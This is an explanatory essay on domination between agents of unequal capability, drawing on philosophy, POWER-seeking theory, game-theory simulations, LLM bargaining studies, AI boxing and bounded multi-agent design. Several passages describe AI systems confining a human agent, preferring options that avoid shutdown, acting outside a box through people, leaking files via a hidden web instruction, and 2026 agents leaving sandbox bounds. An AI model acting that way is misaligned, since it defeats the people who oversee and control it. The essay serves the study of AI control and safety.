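# Domination and control between agents of unequal capability

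## What does it mean for one agent to dominate another?

Domination is a lasting relation between two agents in which the stronger can set the limits of what the weaker can bring about, and the weaker cannot do the same in return. This relation can hold between a landlord and a tenant who has nowhere else to go, an occupying army and a town, two animals in a troop, or a company and an AI system it runs. Political philosophers have written the most about domination, because they want to know when a person counts as free. Biologists use the related word "dominance" for rank order in animal groups, and game theorists use it for an unrelated concept.

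### The basic terms

An agent is anything that selects actions by their expected results, such as a person, an animal, a state, a firm or an AI system. A dog that scratches at the back door because scratching has made someone open it before is an agent in this sense, unlike a door that swings in the wind.

Control is the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, given what the others do. An agent can therefore lose control without changing at all. For example, a tenant with a key to the shared garden can eat lunch there until the landlord changes the lock. Capability is what an agent can do with given resources, including how well it predicts and plans. A skilled cook can make dinner from a half-empty cupboard when a less skilled one could only make toast. An agent can have a lot of capability and little control, or the reverse. A chess grandmaster in a prison cell may out-think the guard,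 but only the guard can unlock the door.

Philosophers file both ideas under "power-to", as opposed to power over somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* gives Thomas Hobbes as a classic source, for whom power was a person's present means of obtaining some future good. (A formal relative, written POWER in capitals, measures an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from a given position.)

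An agent's option set is the actions open to it at a given time. A commuter at a train station might be able to take the train, a bus or a taxi, or go home. A rail strike removes the train from that set.

Agents also differ in how they choose from the list. For an optimiser, more is always better, so it takes the option it expects to serve its goal best, like a house seller who reads all five offers and takes the highest. A satisficer accepts any option whose outcome reaches a fixed threshold. For example, a driver might take the first free parking space within five minutes' walk of the office without looking for a nearer one. There are several kinds of satisficer, which differ in what they do after reaching the threshold.

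Suppose two agents, A and B, divide 100 units of a resource such as land, money or computing time. A is stronger and holds 80 units, while B holds 20. If B is an optimiser, it wants more until it has all 100, but if it is a satisficer with a threshold of 20, it is content with what it has.

### Influence, bargaining and dominant strategies

The 80–20 split does not by itself settle whether A dominates B, because B may have taken A's advice about how much to keep. In that case A influenced B, meaning that A changed what B did. Most influence leaves the other agent free to ignore it, as when a friend recommends a restaurant.

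B may instead have struck a poor deal. The test is how easily B could go elsewhere. The political theorist Frank Lovett, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) surveys at length, argued in 2010 that one party has little power over another who can easily leave the relationship. A worker who could find an equally good job next week depends very little on the present employer, however rich the employer is. If B can buy what it needs from a third party, A's 80 units give it little more than a strong bargaining position. But if A is the only source, it has more than a bargaining advantage, because it can determine what B is able to do by setting the price.

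In game theory, dominance is a relation between one agent's strategies, so an agent can have a dominant strategy while another agent dominates it. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives the agent a better result whatever the other players do. Suppose B can store its 20 units in a vault or in an open field. If A raids, B keeps 18 units from the vault or 10 from the field. If A stays away, B keeps 20 from the vault or 19 from the field, because one spoils. The vault is better in both cases, so it is B's dominant strategy, but A can still raid B whenever it likes.

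### Wentworth's three notions of power

John Wentworth's *Three Notions of “Power”* draws another set of distinctions, using three people as examples. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, received gifts and a show of submission from foreign envoys, and often gave them more valuable gifts in return. Kevin Systrom co-founded Instagram, which Facebook bought for $1 billion in 2012. He presumably made a great deal of money, but he had hardly anyone to command, since the firm had 13 employees. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox in 1774 to protect them from smallpox, twenty years before Edward Jenner popularized the method. Louis XV of France, who had both rank and wealth, died of smallpox in 1774.

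The emperor had dominance, which Wentworth treats as a matter of who backs down. Dominance forms a ranking because, empirically, if Bob backs down to Alice and Carol backs down to Bob, then Carol also backs down to Alice. Systrom had bargaining power. With enough traders and goods, there is nearly always some way to shift a little value from any one trader to any other, so everything has a price, every trader has a budget, and a single number (roughly, money) measures each trader's position. Jesty got what he wanted, which no single number measures. Skill at preventing smallpox does not convert into skill at proving theorems, and money buys only the steps a person can delegate. On Wentworth's account, most people could not tell a real protection against smallpox from the many fakes, so Jesty had to put the pieces together himself. In the terms above, his advantage was mostly capability.

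Wentworth describes dominance as a "simple evolved hack" that lets animals of modest intelligence avoid damaging fights, and predicts that more capable agents, including future AI systems, would not rely on it heavily. The reason, which Wentworth expands on in the comments, is that hierarchies scale poorly. A hierarchy has almost no built-in way to pass the right information between its members or to give each a precise incentive, so decisions have to wait for the attention of whoever is at the top. Markets convey both information and incentives through prices. A mind capable enough to track everything itself would not need subordinates.

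A commenter replied that this is backwards, because dominance underlies defence, law, taxes and public spending, which smarter agents will still need. The commenter would instead define dominance as the credible ability and willingness to impose costs on particular agents, with backing down as its usual symptom. Wentworth granted that some monopoly on violence might survive, but pictured a single, minimal one that enforces property and contracts and leaves the rest to trade, with no hierarchy beneath it.

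Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of a word. On the rest, the commenter seems to have the stronger argument in the case of A and B. Wentworth's argument from scale is about using dominance to organise work, and A may have no interest in organising B's work. A wants B to stay at 20, which requires far less information than running B's affairs would. The exchange doesn't settle the separate question of whether very capable agents would find agreements that make coercion pointless. Both sides argue from intuition and history (market economies against autocracies, the abolition of slavery), without a model or a test.

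Domination requires a weaker party that continues to act, but within limits. As another comment points out, a driver who bulldozes an anthill without ever noticing the ants has not dominated them.

### Pettit's account: a capacity that need not be used

If dominance depends on who backs down, an observer can identify it from behaviour. The philosopher Philip Pettit (1996), in *Freedom as Antipower*, instead defined domination as a capacity, which no record of behaviour can fully capture. On his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, calls this three-part formula the clearest statement of the idea.

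Interference here means tampering with someone's options. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a bicycle to illustrate Pettit's three forms of it. Someone who crushes the bicycle removes the option of riding it. Someone who slashes the tyre replaces that option with a worse one, riding it after a repair. Someone who tells a gullible owner that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option, which is where influence gradually becomes interference.

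Domination involves a capacity to interfere, which an agent can have without ever using it. Pettit's tradition, which calls itself republican after the Roman republic, often uses the example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes. If freedom were just the absence of actual interference, the slave would be free. Yet the master could step in at any moment, and the slave, knowing this, will tend to shape his conduct to suit the master. Interference can also occur without domination. An alcoholic, for example, may thank the friend who locks up the drinks cupboard.

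Two agents, A and B, could go ten years without either threatening the other, with B ending each year with 20 units. In one case, a court that both must obey would stop A from reducing B's share. In the other, A could cut B to 5 units at any time but has never wanted to. A record of who backed down would look the same in both cases, but if A's wishes changed, B would keep its 20 units only in the first. B may also already behave differently in the second case, because it has reason not to ask for more than 20 units. Requests that B never makes cause no recorded conflicts, so measuring domination by counting conflicts will give the most complete cases the lowest scores.

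Nobody observes a capacity directly, and if mere capacity is enough for domination, the definition may count nearly everyone as a dominator. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia give the examples of a gentle giant who could overpower his neighbours but never would, and a nurse who could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. One reply is to count only what an agent can do without risk of penalty, which would mostly exclude a giant in a town with working police. Dorothea Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2019) gives a case that penalties do not obviously settle. A mugger has a victim wholly in his power for two minutes. But if the mugger has just escaped slavery and the victim is an elderly slaveholder, it seems odd to say that the mugger dominates. Gädeke answers that domination rests on unequal standing in a society's norms, and that the mugger has only an opportunistic capacity.

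That answer suits her subject, but it is hard to apply to wolves, or to states that recognise no common law. Requiring the relation to last has most of the same benefit with fewer difficulties, since it excludes the mugger, whose advantage is brief, but still includes the slaveholder. Requiring that the weaker agent cannot reply in kind also deals with a puzzle from Andreas Schmidt. In 2018 he described two equally fast gunslingers, each able to kill the other at will, and said that they dominate each other. Lovett accepted this and dropped inequality from his own definition. It seems better to say that the gunslingers deter each other and to keep "domination" for unequal cases. The political theorist Iris Young also understood it this way when she wrote of people who "determine without reciprocation" the conditions of others' actions.

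Ian Shapiro's objection is harder to answer. Suppose a playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everybody knows he only beats up the black ones. On the capacity view, he dominates all the smaller children equally, yet only the black children have much reason to fear him. Capacity determines what could happen to the weaker agent but not how likely it is, so anyone who wants to predict what will happen also needs to know how the stronger agent has behaved.

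Philosophers also disagree about what would make A's power harmless. Arnold and Harris (2017), in *What is arbitrary power?*, distinguish three answers. Lovett holds that power is arbitrary when nothing constrains it. Pettit first held that power is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of those subject to it, and later that it is arbitrary when those people do not control it. Suppose A writes a rule, "B keeps 20", and hands it to independent judges who enforce it even against A. On Lovett's test, A's domination of B has shrunk or ended. On Pettit's later test it has not, because B had no say in the rule. Either way, B can now plan around the rule, which it could not do when its share depended on A's mood.

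### When the gap in capability is very large

Pettit had people and governments in mind, but Hamilton applies the idea to the companies behind advertising and social-media algorithms. In Hamilton's example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that targeted advertisements will not give away the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, yet he has changed what he does. The parallel with the slave holds, but only weakly, because the man can easily avoid the targeting by using a private window. Hamilton also reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram disagree. They argue that an algorithm cannot be a dominating agent because it has no will, though they accept that a bank's lending algorithm may carry out the will of the people who built it.

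Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers the extreme case of an AI system far more capable than the people it helps to govern. The usual republican remedy for domination is to reform institutions, such as by restricting the mandate, replacing the officials or adding a court of appeal. Rost argues that this works only while the overseers can judge what they oversee. A central bank knows more about money than a parliament does, but legislators with staff economists can tell whether inflation is on target, and they can change the bank's mandate if it is not. When the gap in capability is too wide, demanding reasons, judging performance and imposing sanctions all fail together, because they all depend on the ability to evaluate the system. The call for institutional reform "loses its target" when the gap itself is the source of domination. A legal right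 to override the system is then of little use, because the overseers lack the practical capacity to exercise it.

This is persuasive about remedies, but it does not establish that a capability gap produces domination. Rost's system already holds an office with real authority, which gives it the means to interfere, whereas the grandmaster in the cell has the capability but no such means. Rost also considers only a single system and allows that several systems checking one another might change the result.

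### Three ways of holding the weaker agent

Suppose A has a lasting and uncontrolled capacity to interfere with B, and wants B to hold no more than 20 units without destroying B. A can restrict access by closing off the options through which B could gain a twenty-first unit. It can deter B by leaving those options open but punishing growth in control, so that B expects to lose more than it gains by using them. Or it can lower B's capability so that B achieves less with whatever it holds.

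How much of this A needs depends on B's threat, meaning the loss B could inflict on A by turning against it, and on B's predictability, meaning how well A can forecast what B will do, including in situations new to both. It also depends on what B wants. An optimiser with 20 units still has a reason to look for gaps in A's arrangements, while a satisficer whose threshold is 20 seems to have none.

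## When does one agent's gain in control cost another?

A has a reason to limit B's control only if that control could leave A worse off. When the two divide a fixed 100 units, any gain for B is a loss for A, so if B goes from 20 units to 21, A goes from 80 to 79. Control is less simple, because it includes what B could do as well as what B has. If B copies the key to A's storehouse, A still has 80 units that evening but may have 60 the next morning. But if B learns to grow more food on the land it already farms, B's control grows and A loses nothing.

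### POWER: an average over goals

POWER, the formal measure, puts a number on an agent's position without assuming what the agent wants. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it by averaging. Draw a goal at random and work out how well the agent could do from where it stands if it acted perfectly. Then do the same for every other goal it might have had. The average, suitably scaled, is the agent's POWER:

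$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the agent's position and $R$ is a goal, written as a reward for being in each position. $V^{*}_{R}$ is the total reward the agent would collect from $s$ by acting as well as possible, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count toward that total. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting position, which the agent did not choose, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

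In a small example from Turner and colleagues, every position has a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets that position's reward, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two positions takes the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3. With three positions, the average would be 3/4. Each extra option raises POWER, but by less than the one before.

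Turner and colleagues then proved that in many environments, including many where someone can shut the agent down, keeping options open is best for most goals. The proof covers optimisers that never make mistakes, and a satisficer may behave differently. The measure also depends on which goals are averaged. If every goal was to stay in the dead end, the dead end would have the highest POWER. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that agents seek power whatever their goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power. For example, if B has to choose between a boat and a horse, neither gives it more control in every situation.

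### Dividing a fixed total

The one-agent formula leaves A out, even though what B can achieve depends on whether A locks the storehouse. In a 2021 project that Alex Turner mentored, Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER to games with several players. The extended version measures how much a player could get by choosing its best strategy while the other players' strategies stay fixed, again averaged over the goals the player might have.

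Stavrianos's main result is about constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs add up to the same total whatever happens. He proved that the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it if and only if they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. For example, drivers who all keep to the left are in a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who switches to the right alone will crash.

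The proof starts from the fact that a player can always keep its current strategy, so its POWER is at least what it currently expects to get. The amounts all the players currently expect add up to the fixed total, so their POWER adds up to at least that total. The two sums are equal only if no player could do better than it is doing now, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

In matching pennies, A and B each show a coin. A gets 1 if the coins match, B gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so the total is always 1. If both always play heads, A gets 1 and could not do better, so A's POWER is 1. B could also have got 1 by playing tails, so B's POWER is 1 as well and the sum is 2. If both toss their coins fairly, neither can average more than 1/2, and the sum is 1. If both play heads 70% of the time, each could average 0.7, and the sum is 1.4.

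The excess over the total comes from missed chances. Suppose B holds 20 units and could take 10 more through a gate that A has left open, but B hasn't noticed the gate. A's POWER is 80 and B's is 30. These add up to 110 because both include the same 10 units. When A shuts the gate, B's POWER falls to 20 and the sum falls to 100. A gains no units, but it can no longer lose those 10. Stavrianos calls the general pattern "power-scarcity": as agents get better at taking their chances and denying them to others, one agent's gain in POWER tends to reduce the POWER of another.

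A commenter found the theorem underwhelming because it seemed fairly obvious that better play by one side of a fixed-total game leaves less for the other. Turner replied that it hadn't been obvious to him. He had expected the players' POWER to add up to a constant however well they played, and at first he didn't believe the result. The commenter is probably right that the theorem supports an intuition most people already had, but it adds that the trade-off becomes strict only once neither side is making mistakes. While A leaves gates open, B's POWER can rise without any fall in A's.

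Few relationships are constant-sum. If B's irrigation ditch turns 100 units into 120, both can end up with more. The opposite extreme from a constant-sum game is one in which the players always receive the same payoff, so anything B can achieve for itself it also achieves for A. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up to Stavrianos's post, treats the two extremes as limiting cases of a general link, still hypothetical, between how much agents' goals agree and how scarce POWER is.

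Even when A and B share a goal, A may have reason to watch how much control B has. Li and Dennis point out in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that a team trained only to do its task well can come to depend on one member, whose failure or hostility would then ruin the result for everyone. A hospital where only one person can run the pharmacy has this problem even if that person is devoted to the patients.

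### Unrelated goals in a shared maze

Many pairs of agents are neither partners nor rivals and simply want different things. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied this case in a simulated maze of 31 cells, with one agent standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI system. They drew many goals at random for the human agent and worked out the best policy (a rule that picks a move in every situation) for each. They then froze those policies and trained the AI agent against them, on goals drawn independently of the human agent's, so only the AI agent could adapt to the other.

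Harris and Suo then calculated each agent's POWER for all 961 combinations of positions. For the human agent, they used what its frozen policies would earn with the AI agent present, which is less than the best it could do. They correlated the two sets of values. The correlation would be −1 if whatever was good for one agent was equally bad for the other, and 0 if the two were unrelated. They ran the test for short-sighted agents ($\gamma=0.1$) and far-sighted ones ($\gamma=0.99$), with and without a rule against sharing a cell.

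| | Agents can pass through each other | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, even though the goals were unrelated. Junctions were useful for many goals, and the human agent did worse when the AI agent stood on one. In one pair of positions that Harris and Suo compare, the human agent's POWER was 0.680 with the AI agent in a corridor and 0.653 with it at a junction.

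Banning the agents from sharing a cell gave short-sighted agents a common interest in keeping apart, because both lost POWER when they stood next to each other and got in each other's way. But the ban brought far-sighted agents into sharper conflict. The AI agent's POWER was highest where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor, and the human agent's POWER was low in the cells where this could happen. Harris and Suo mention, without showing the data, that the advantage of blocking the corridor appeared quite suddenly as they raised $\gamma$ above 0.9.

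The agents can walk through each other, but they still compete because the experiment defines goals over both agents' positions. Each goal assigns a reward to every combination of positions, so the human agent might want to be at the exit while the AI agent is in the far corner. If each agent cared only about its own cell, the left-hand column of the table would show no conflict. People and states often do care where others are and what they are doing, so the assumption is reasonable, but the experiment cannot show how often it holds.

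The set-up also heavily favours the AI agent. It knows exactly how the human agent will move, both agents see the whole maze, and a human who could learn would presumably stop walking into the dead end. Perhaps because of this, the AI agent's POWER hardly depended on where the human agent stood when the two could overlap. The weaker agent, however, lost out when the stronger one had more options. The stronger agent had a clear incentive to confine the weaker one only when it could physically block the other's movement and looked far enough ahead to see the benefit.

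Turner has since added a warning to his own copy of Stavrianos's post that applies to all of this work. He writes that it is a mistake to treat a reward function as an agent's goal, because in training a reward mostly adjusts the system's behaviour and need not become its goal. POWER describes how valuable a position would be to an agent pursuing a given goal, but it doesn't show whether a trained system pursues one.

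### Settling who gives way

A fight between two animals or two states usually risks injury to both sides, unlike blocking a corridor in the maze. Game theorists model such fights with the Hawk-Dove game, also called Chicken. Two agents want the same thing, such as a carcass, and each either fights for it (hawk) or gives way (dove). The payoffs below, with A's first, are from *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024).

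| | B plays dove | B plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays dove** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **A plays hawk** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

The total ranges from 3 down to −20, so this is not a constant-sum game, and both agents want to avoid a fight. If A is sure to play hawk, B does best to play dove, since −2 is better than −10, and if B is sure to play dove, A does best to play hawk. A playing hawk and B playing dove is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is the reverse.

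In another equilibrium, the agents have not settled who gives way, and each plays hawk at random with probability 5/13. They then fight in about one meeting in seven, and each averages about −0.8. A settled order raises their combined payoff from about −1.5 to 3, but the dominant agent gains more than the whole of that increase. The agent that gives way gets −2, which is worse than its average without a settled order. It still gives way because its opponent is sure to fight, and fighting back would leave it with −10.

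Rachum and colleagues tested whether agents would find such an order by themselves. They trained 300 separate populations of six agents, each agent with its own neural network. In every round the agents met in random pairs, and each agent could observe only which opponent it faced. A standard learning algorithm adjusted each agent to raise its own score, and the researchers did not program in a ranking. In the populations they examined closely, every pair still settled into a stable relation in which one agent usually fought and the other usually gave way.

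Who ended up on top was largely arbitrary. The 300 populations arrived at 248 different hierarchies, and only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which X is over Y, Y is over Z and Z is over X. Agents needed to be able to recognise their opponents, and the dominance relations weakened as Rachum and colleagues added more noise to the observation of an opponent's identity. Once an order existed, the agents enforced it without a central authority. A dominant agent had learned to play hawk against its subordinates every time, so a subordinate that tried to fight usually got −10.

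The dominance order could persist even after most of the agents that had created it were replaced. When Rachum and colleagues placed two trained agents among four untrained ones, the untrained agents reproduced the original order among themselves with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with an average of 50% expected by chance.

All six agents began with the same abilities, so the ranking did not require a gap in capability, and it falls short of domination. A subordinate that plays hawk can leave both itself and its superior with −10, and it holds back only because it expects the superior to fight anyway. A difference in strength would presumably make the ranking less arbitrary, but Rachum and colleagues did not test this. Their early trials with faster learning also produced unstable orders, in which agents held a rank for a while and then changed places.

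### What a more capable negotiator gains

Researchers have varied capability most directly in bargaining. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price. The buyer's agent had a budget, the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost, and they had up to 30 rounds to reach a deal.

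Zhu and colleagues measured how much a weaker agent costs its user. As a baseline, they had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, bargain with itself. They then replaced one side with a weaker model and looked at the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

| Weaker model | As buyer, pays | As seller, receives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% more | 14.1% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% more | 7.6% less |
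| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% more | 6.9% less |

A weak seller lost far more than a weak buyer, probably in large part because the retail price limited how much a buyer could overpay. Two strong agents settled about 6% below retail, so even a buyer that won no discount would have paid only 6% or 7% more than that baseline. The price could fall much further before it reached the seller's costs. The average price was around $1.4 million, so a few houses strongly affect these percentages. The seller's figures measure the drop in the price received, and because the cost of the goods stays the same, the percentage loss of profit would be larger.

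Zhu and colleagues tested six versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and found that within this family too, larger models generally got better deals, both as buyers and as sellers. Some of the weaker models' losses came from simple mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Many buyers' agents also revealed their budget when the seller asked, despite instructions to avoid doing so, and the seller then aimed for that figure.

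Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) made a similar comparison with real belongings. Sixty-nine of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell for them in an office marketplace. In two of the marketplace's four parallel versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, roughly 12–13% of the mean price of about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

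The employees mostly failed to notice, rating the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. This was a pilot by a company testing its own models on its own staff, but the assignment was random and the goods were real.

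Other studies measure how agents divide the surplus, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the stronger models captured about half the surplus as buyers (44–50% for OpenAI's o3 and 42–48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro), while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash got 17–30%. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chains, likewise finds that capability tends to produce balanced splits and that a more capable buyer does not necessarily get more for its user. When the researchers tripled the margin to be divided, the most capable model's share as buyer stayed fairly steady, while weaker models took a larger share.

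These studies have no common scale of capability, so nobody can yet say how much advantage a gap of a given size gives. In all of them, though, the weaker party could refuse. A seller that would rather keep the house than accept an offer can keep it, which limits how much even a brilliant buyer can extract. If a trade between A and B would create 10 extra units, and B bargained as badly as Gemini 2.5 Flash, B would still get two or three of them and grow from 20 units to 22 or 23. A would get most of the gain, but to keep B at 20 it would need something other than bargaining skill.

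## How does restricting access keep a weaker agent within bounds?

A can hold B at 20 units by removing B's means of getting more. Suppose B could grow by planting more seed, digging a well in the right place, or selling its surplus in a town across the river. A could shrink B's option set by buying up the seed (a resource), hiding the map of the groundwater (information), or closing the bridge (a channel between B and the rest of the world).

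If A closes the bridge over a river, B can't use it, whatever its reason for wanting to cross. A therefore needs to know very little about B's goals, which helps if B is a stranger or often changes its mind. But A does need to know the other ways across. If there is a ford upstream that A has never heard of, B may still be able to cross.

### Denial and punishment

A could instead leave the bridge open and threaten to burn B's barn if B sells anything in the town. B can still cross, so the limit now depends on what B wants and believes. The political scientist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction for nuclear strategy in the late 1950s. As Yamashita explains in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Snyder held that deterrence influences an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces what the enemy can do.

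Snyder also distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens an attacker with more harm than the attack is worth, from deterrence by denial, which convinces the attacker that the attack will fail. He accepted that the two can overlap. For example, soldiers who hold a border against an attack also punish the attackers by killing some of them.

Yamashita compares the two using a condition from another political scientist, Alexander George. With the letters slightly changed, an attacker is likely to hold back when

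$$p(C+R)>(1-p)G$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the defender responds, $C$ is what the attacker loses by carrying out the attack itself, $R$ is the damage the attacker expects from the response, and $G$ is what the attacker gains if the defender does not respond.

Suppose B could gain 5 units by raiding A's storehouse. If a wall stops nine raids in ten, and B loses 2 units in broken tools each time it is stopped, the wall deters B, because 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 is more than 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Suppose instead that A has no wall but threatens to take all 20 of B's units, and B puts the chance of this at 25%. This also deters B, because 0.25 × 20 = 5 is more than 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. But if B lowers its estimates of both probabilities by ten percentage points, the wall still deters it (1.6 against 1) and the threat doesn't (3 against 4.25). The numbers are invented, but they follow Yamashita's pattern,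 in which denial (the wall) is likely, mild and easy to calculate, while punishment (the threat) is less likely, severe and hard to estimate.

The main advantage of restricting access is that it also works on an agent that nobody has managed to persuade. George's condition covers only B's decision, and B may raid anyway because it miscalculates or doesn't care about its tools. The wall will still stop B nine times in ten. With only the threat, A would have an empty storehouse and would have to decide whether to retaliate.

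Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, argues that military writers confuse two ideas of denial. In the tradition that grew out of nuclear strategy, denial is meant to change the adversary's mind, so the defender usually wants the adversary to see it. In the older tradition of naval strategy, denial takes away the adversary's freedom of action and is useful even if it never changes the adversary's mind. Restricting access is denial in the naval sense, so it can work even if A closes the bridge in secret and B finds out only on arrival.

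Denying an agent its objective and taking away its options can each happen without the other. In one of Zilincik's examples, a society that becomes more resilient to terrorism denies terrorists their objective without preventing any attacks. In another, Sun Tzu advised generals to put their own soldiers where they could not retreat, so that they would fight harder. An enemy who surrounds a general's soldiers takes away their option to retreat, which helps the general. In the one-agent formula for POWER, an extra option never makes an agent's position worse, but when others are watching, an agent can gain by having fewer options.

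For AI systems, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes option control, which shapes what a system can do, from motivation control, which shapes its motives. Carlsmith thinks that writers on AI safety concentrate too much on the extremes, such as a system that is safe however bad its motives are. In ordinary life, people mostly rely on a mixture of the two. They prevent crime by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. An office safe doesn't have to defeat every burglar if it makes theft hard enough that a mildly honest employee won't bother. Carlsmith's harder case is a system so capable that it has many easy routes to power, so closing one would achieve little.

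### Boxing and bounded agents

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic account of restricting an AI system's access in *Superintelligence* (2014). He called the method boxing, which means minimizing the system's interaction with the outside world. A developer might run the system on a computer with no network connection, in a locked room, and let it only print answers to questions.

Better locks can't fully secure a boxed system, because it must interact with somebody to be useful. If it prints a recipe for a drug and a chemist makes the drug, the system has acted outside the box through the chemist. Small, unintended interactions are also hard to eliminate. Restricting the system's information is similarly difficult, since a very capable system might infer a lot from the little it sees. Boxing one system also doesn't stop a less careful competitor from building an unboxed one, so boxing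 may only delay the danger.

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (2026), Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues proposed building large systems from many specialised agents, each with deliberately limited capabilities, permissions and budgets. Some of these limits are hard, such as a fixed amount of computing per task or a ban on outside communication. Others are soft, such as a penalty in training for using too much computing. An agent can exceed a soft limit if the task is worth the penalty.

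Hyland and colleagues give the example of an office assistant that can read private files, read any page on the web and send messages outside the company. Each permission is useful, but the combination is dangerous because a hidden instruction on a web page could get the assistant to send the files to a stranger. They would divide the work so that no single agent has all three permissions, and have the agents communicate through channels that people can inspect.

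The designer's choice of which resource to limit also matters. Hyland and colleagues compare two chess programs, one that looks up positions in a stored table and one that calculates ahead. The look-up program improves with more memory but not with more computing time during the game, while the calculating program improves with more computing time but not with more memory. Limiting the look-up program's computing time would therefore not hold it back.

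Hyland and colleagues accept that the proposal has drawbacks. A bounded system gets less general capability from the same amount of computing, and coordinating its parts adds overhead. Some work, such as open-ended research, is hard to divide. The agents could also collude, or the agent that assigns the tasks could gain so much access that it recreates the single powerful system. They propose bounding that agent too, by giving it a narrow mandate or splitting its job. This is sensible, but the argument so far rests mostly on comparisons with firms, markets and living organisms. Among other questions, they want researchers to study when a bounded system does better than a single general one.

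Hard limits also have to be set up correctly. In several tests in 2026, AI agents left the bounds that people had intended for them. An agent's options depend on the permissions it actually has, not the ones its designers meant to give it, so it can use access that someone left open by mistake without breaking through anything. Suppose a sandbox depends on 50 settings, each with a 99% chance of being right. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one setting is wrong is about 40%. With a second, independently configured sandbox of the same quality, the chance that both have a mistake is only about 16%. But if the same engineers copy the settings from one sandbox to the other, they copy the mistakes too, and the second adds almost no protection.

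### What restriction costs

Restricting access also prevents B from doing things that would benefit A. Suppose A owns a tool and would gain 6 units if B used it, but B might also use the tool to grow, in which case A would lose 10. If the probability of growth is $p$, then lending the tool is worth $6-10p$ to A on average. A gains 4 units if $p$ is 0.2 and loses 2 if $p$ is 0.8, so lending benefits A only if $p$ is below 0.6.

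A may have a middle option, such as lending a slower version of the tool. Suppose this earns A 4 units and loses it 5 units if B grows. A then does best to lend the full tool when $p$ is below 0.4, the slower version when $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.8, and nothing when $p$ is above 0.8.

All of this assumes that B can't grow without the tool. If B would build its own with probability $q$, then A loses $10q$ on average by refusing, and lending the full tool is better for A whenever $p-q$ is below 0.6. With $q$ at 0.3, lending is better until $p$ reaches 0.9. Refusing can also raise $q$, because B has more reason to build a tool when it can't borrow one.

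The limit holds whatever B wants, but A still needs some idea of B's goals, and of what else B could do, to judge whether the limit is worth its drawbacks.

### US controls on chips for China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, says they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make advanced chips critical for military advantage. The United States is the stronger side in chips, but it doesn't dominate China, because China can restrict exports too. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China has only suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

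Several later rounds of export controls closed loopholes that earlier ones had left. New rules in October 2023 addressed some of these, and the press already expected further updates at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment and extended its reach to more foreign-made goods, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

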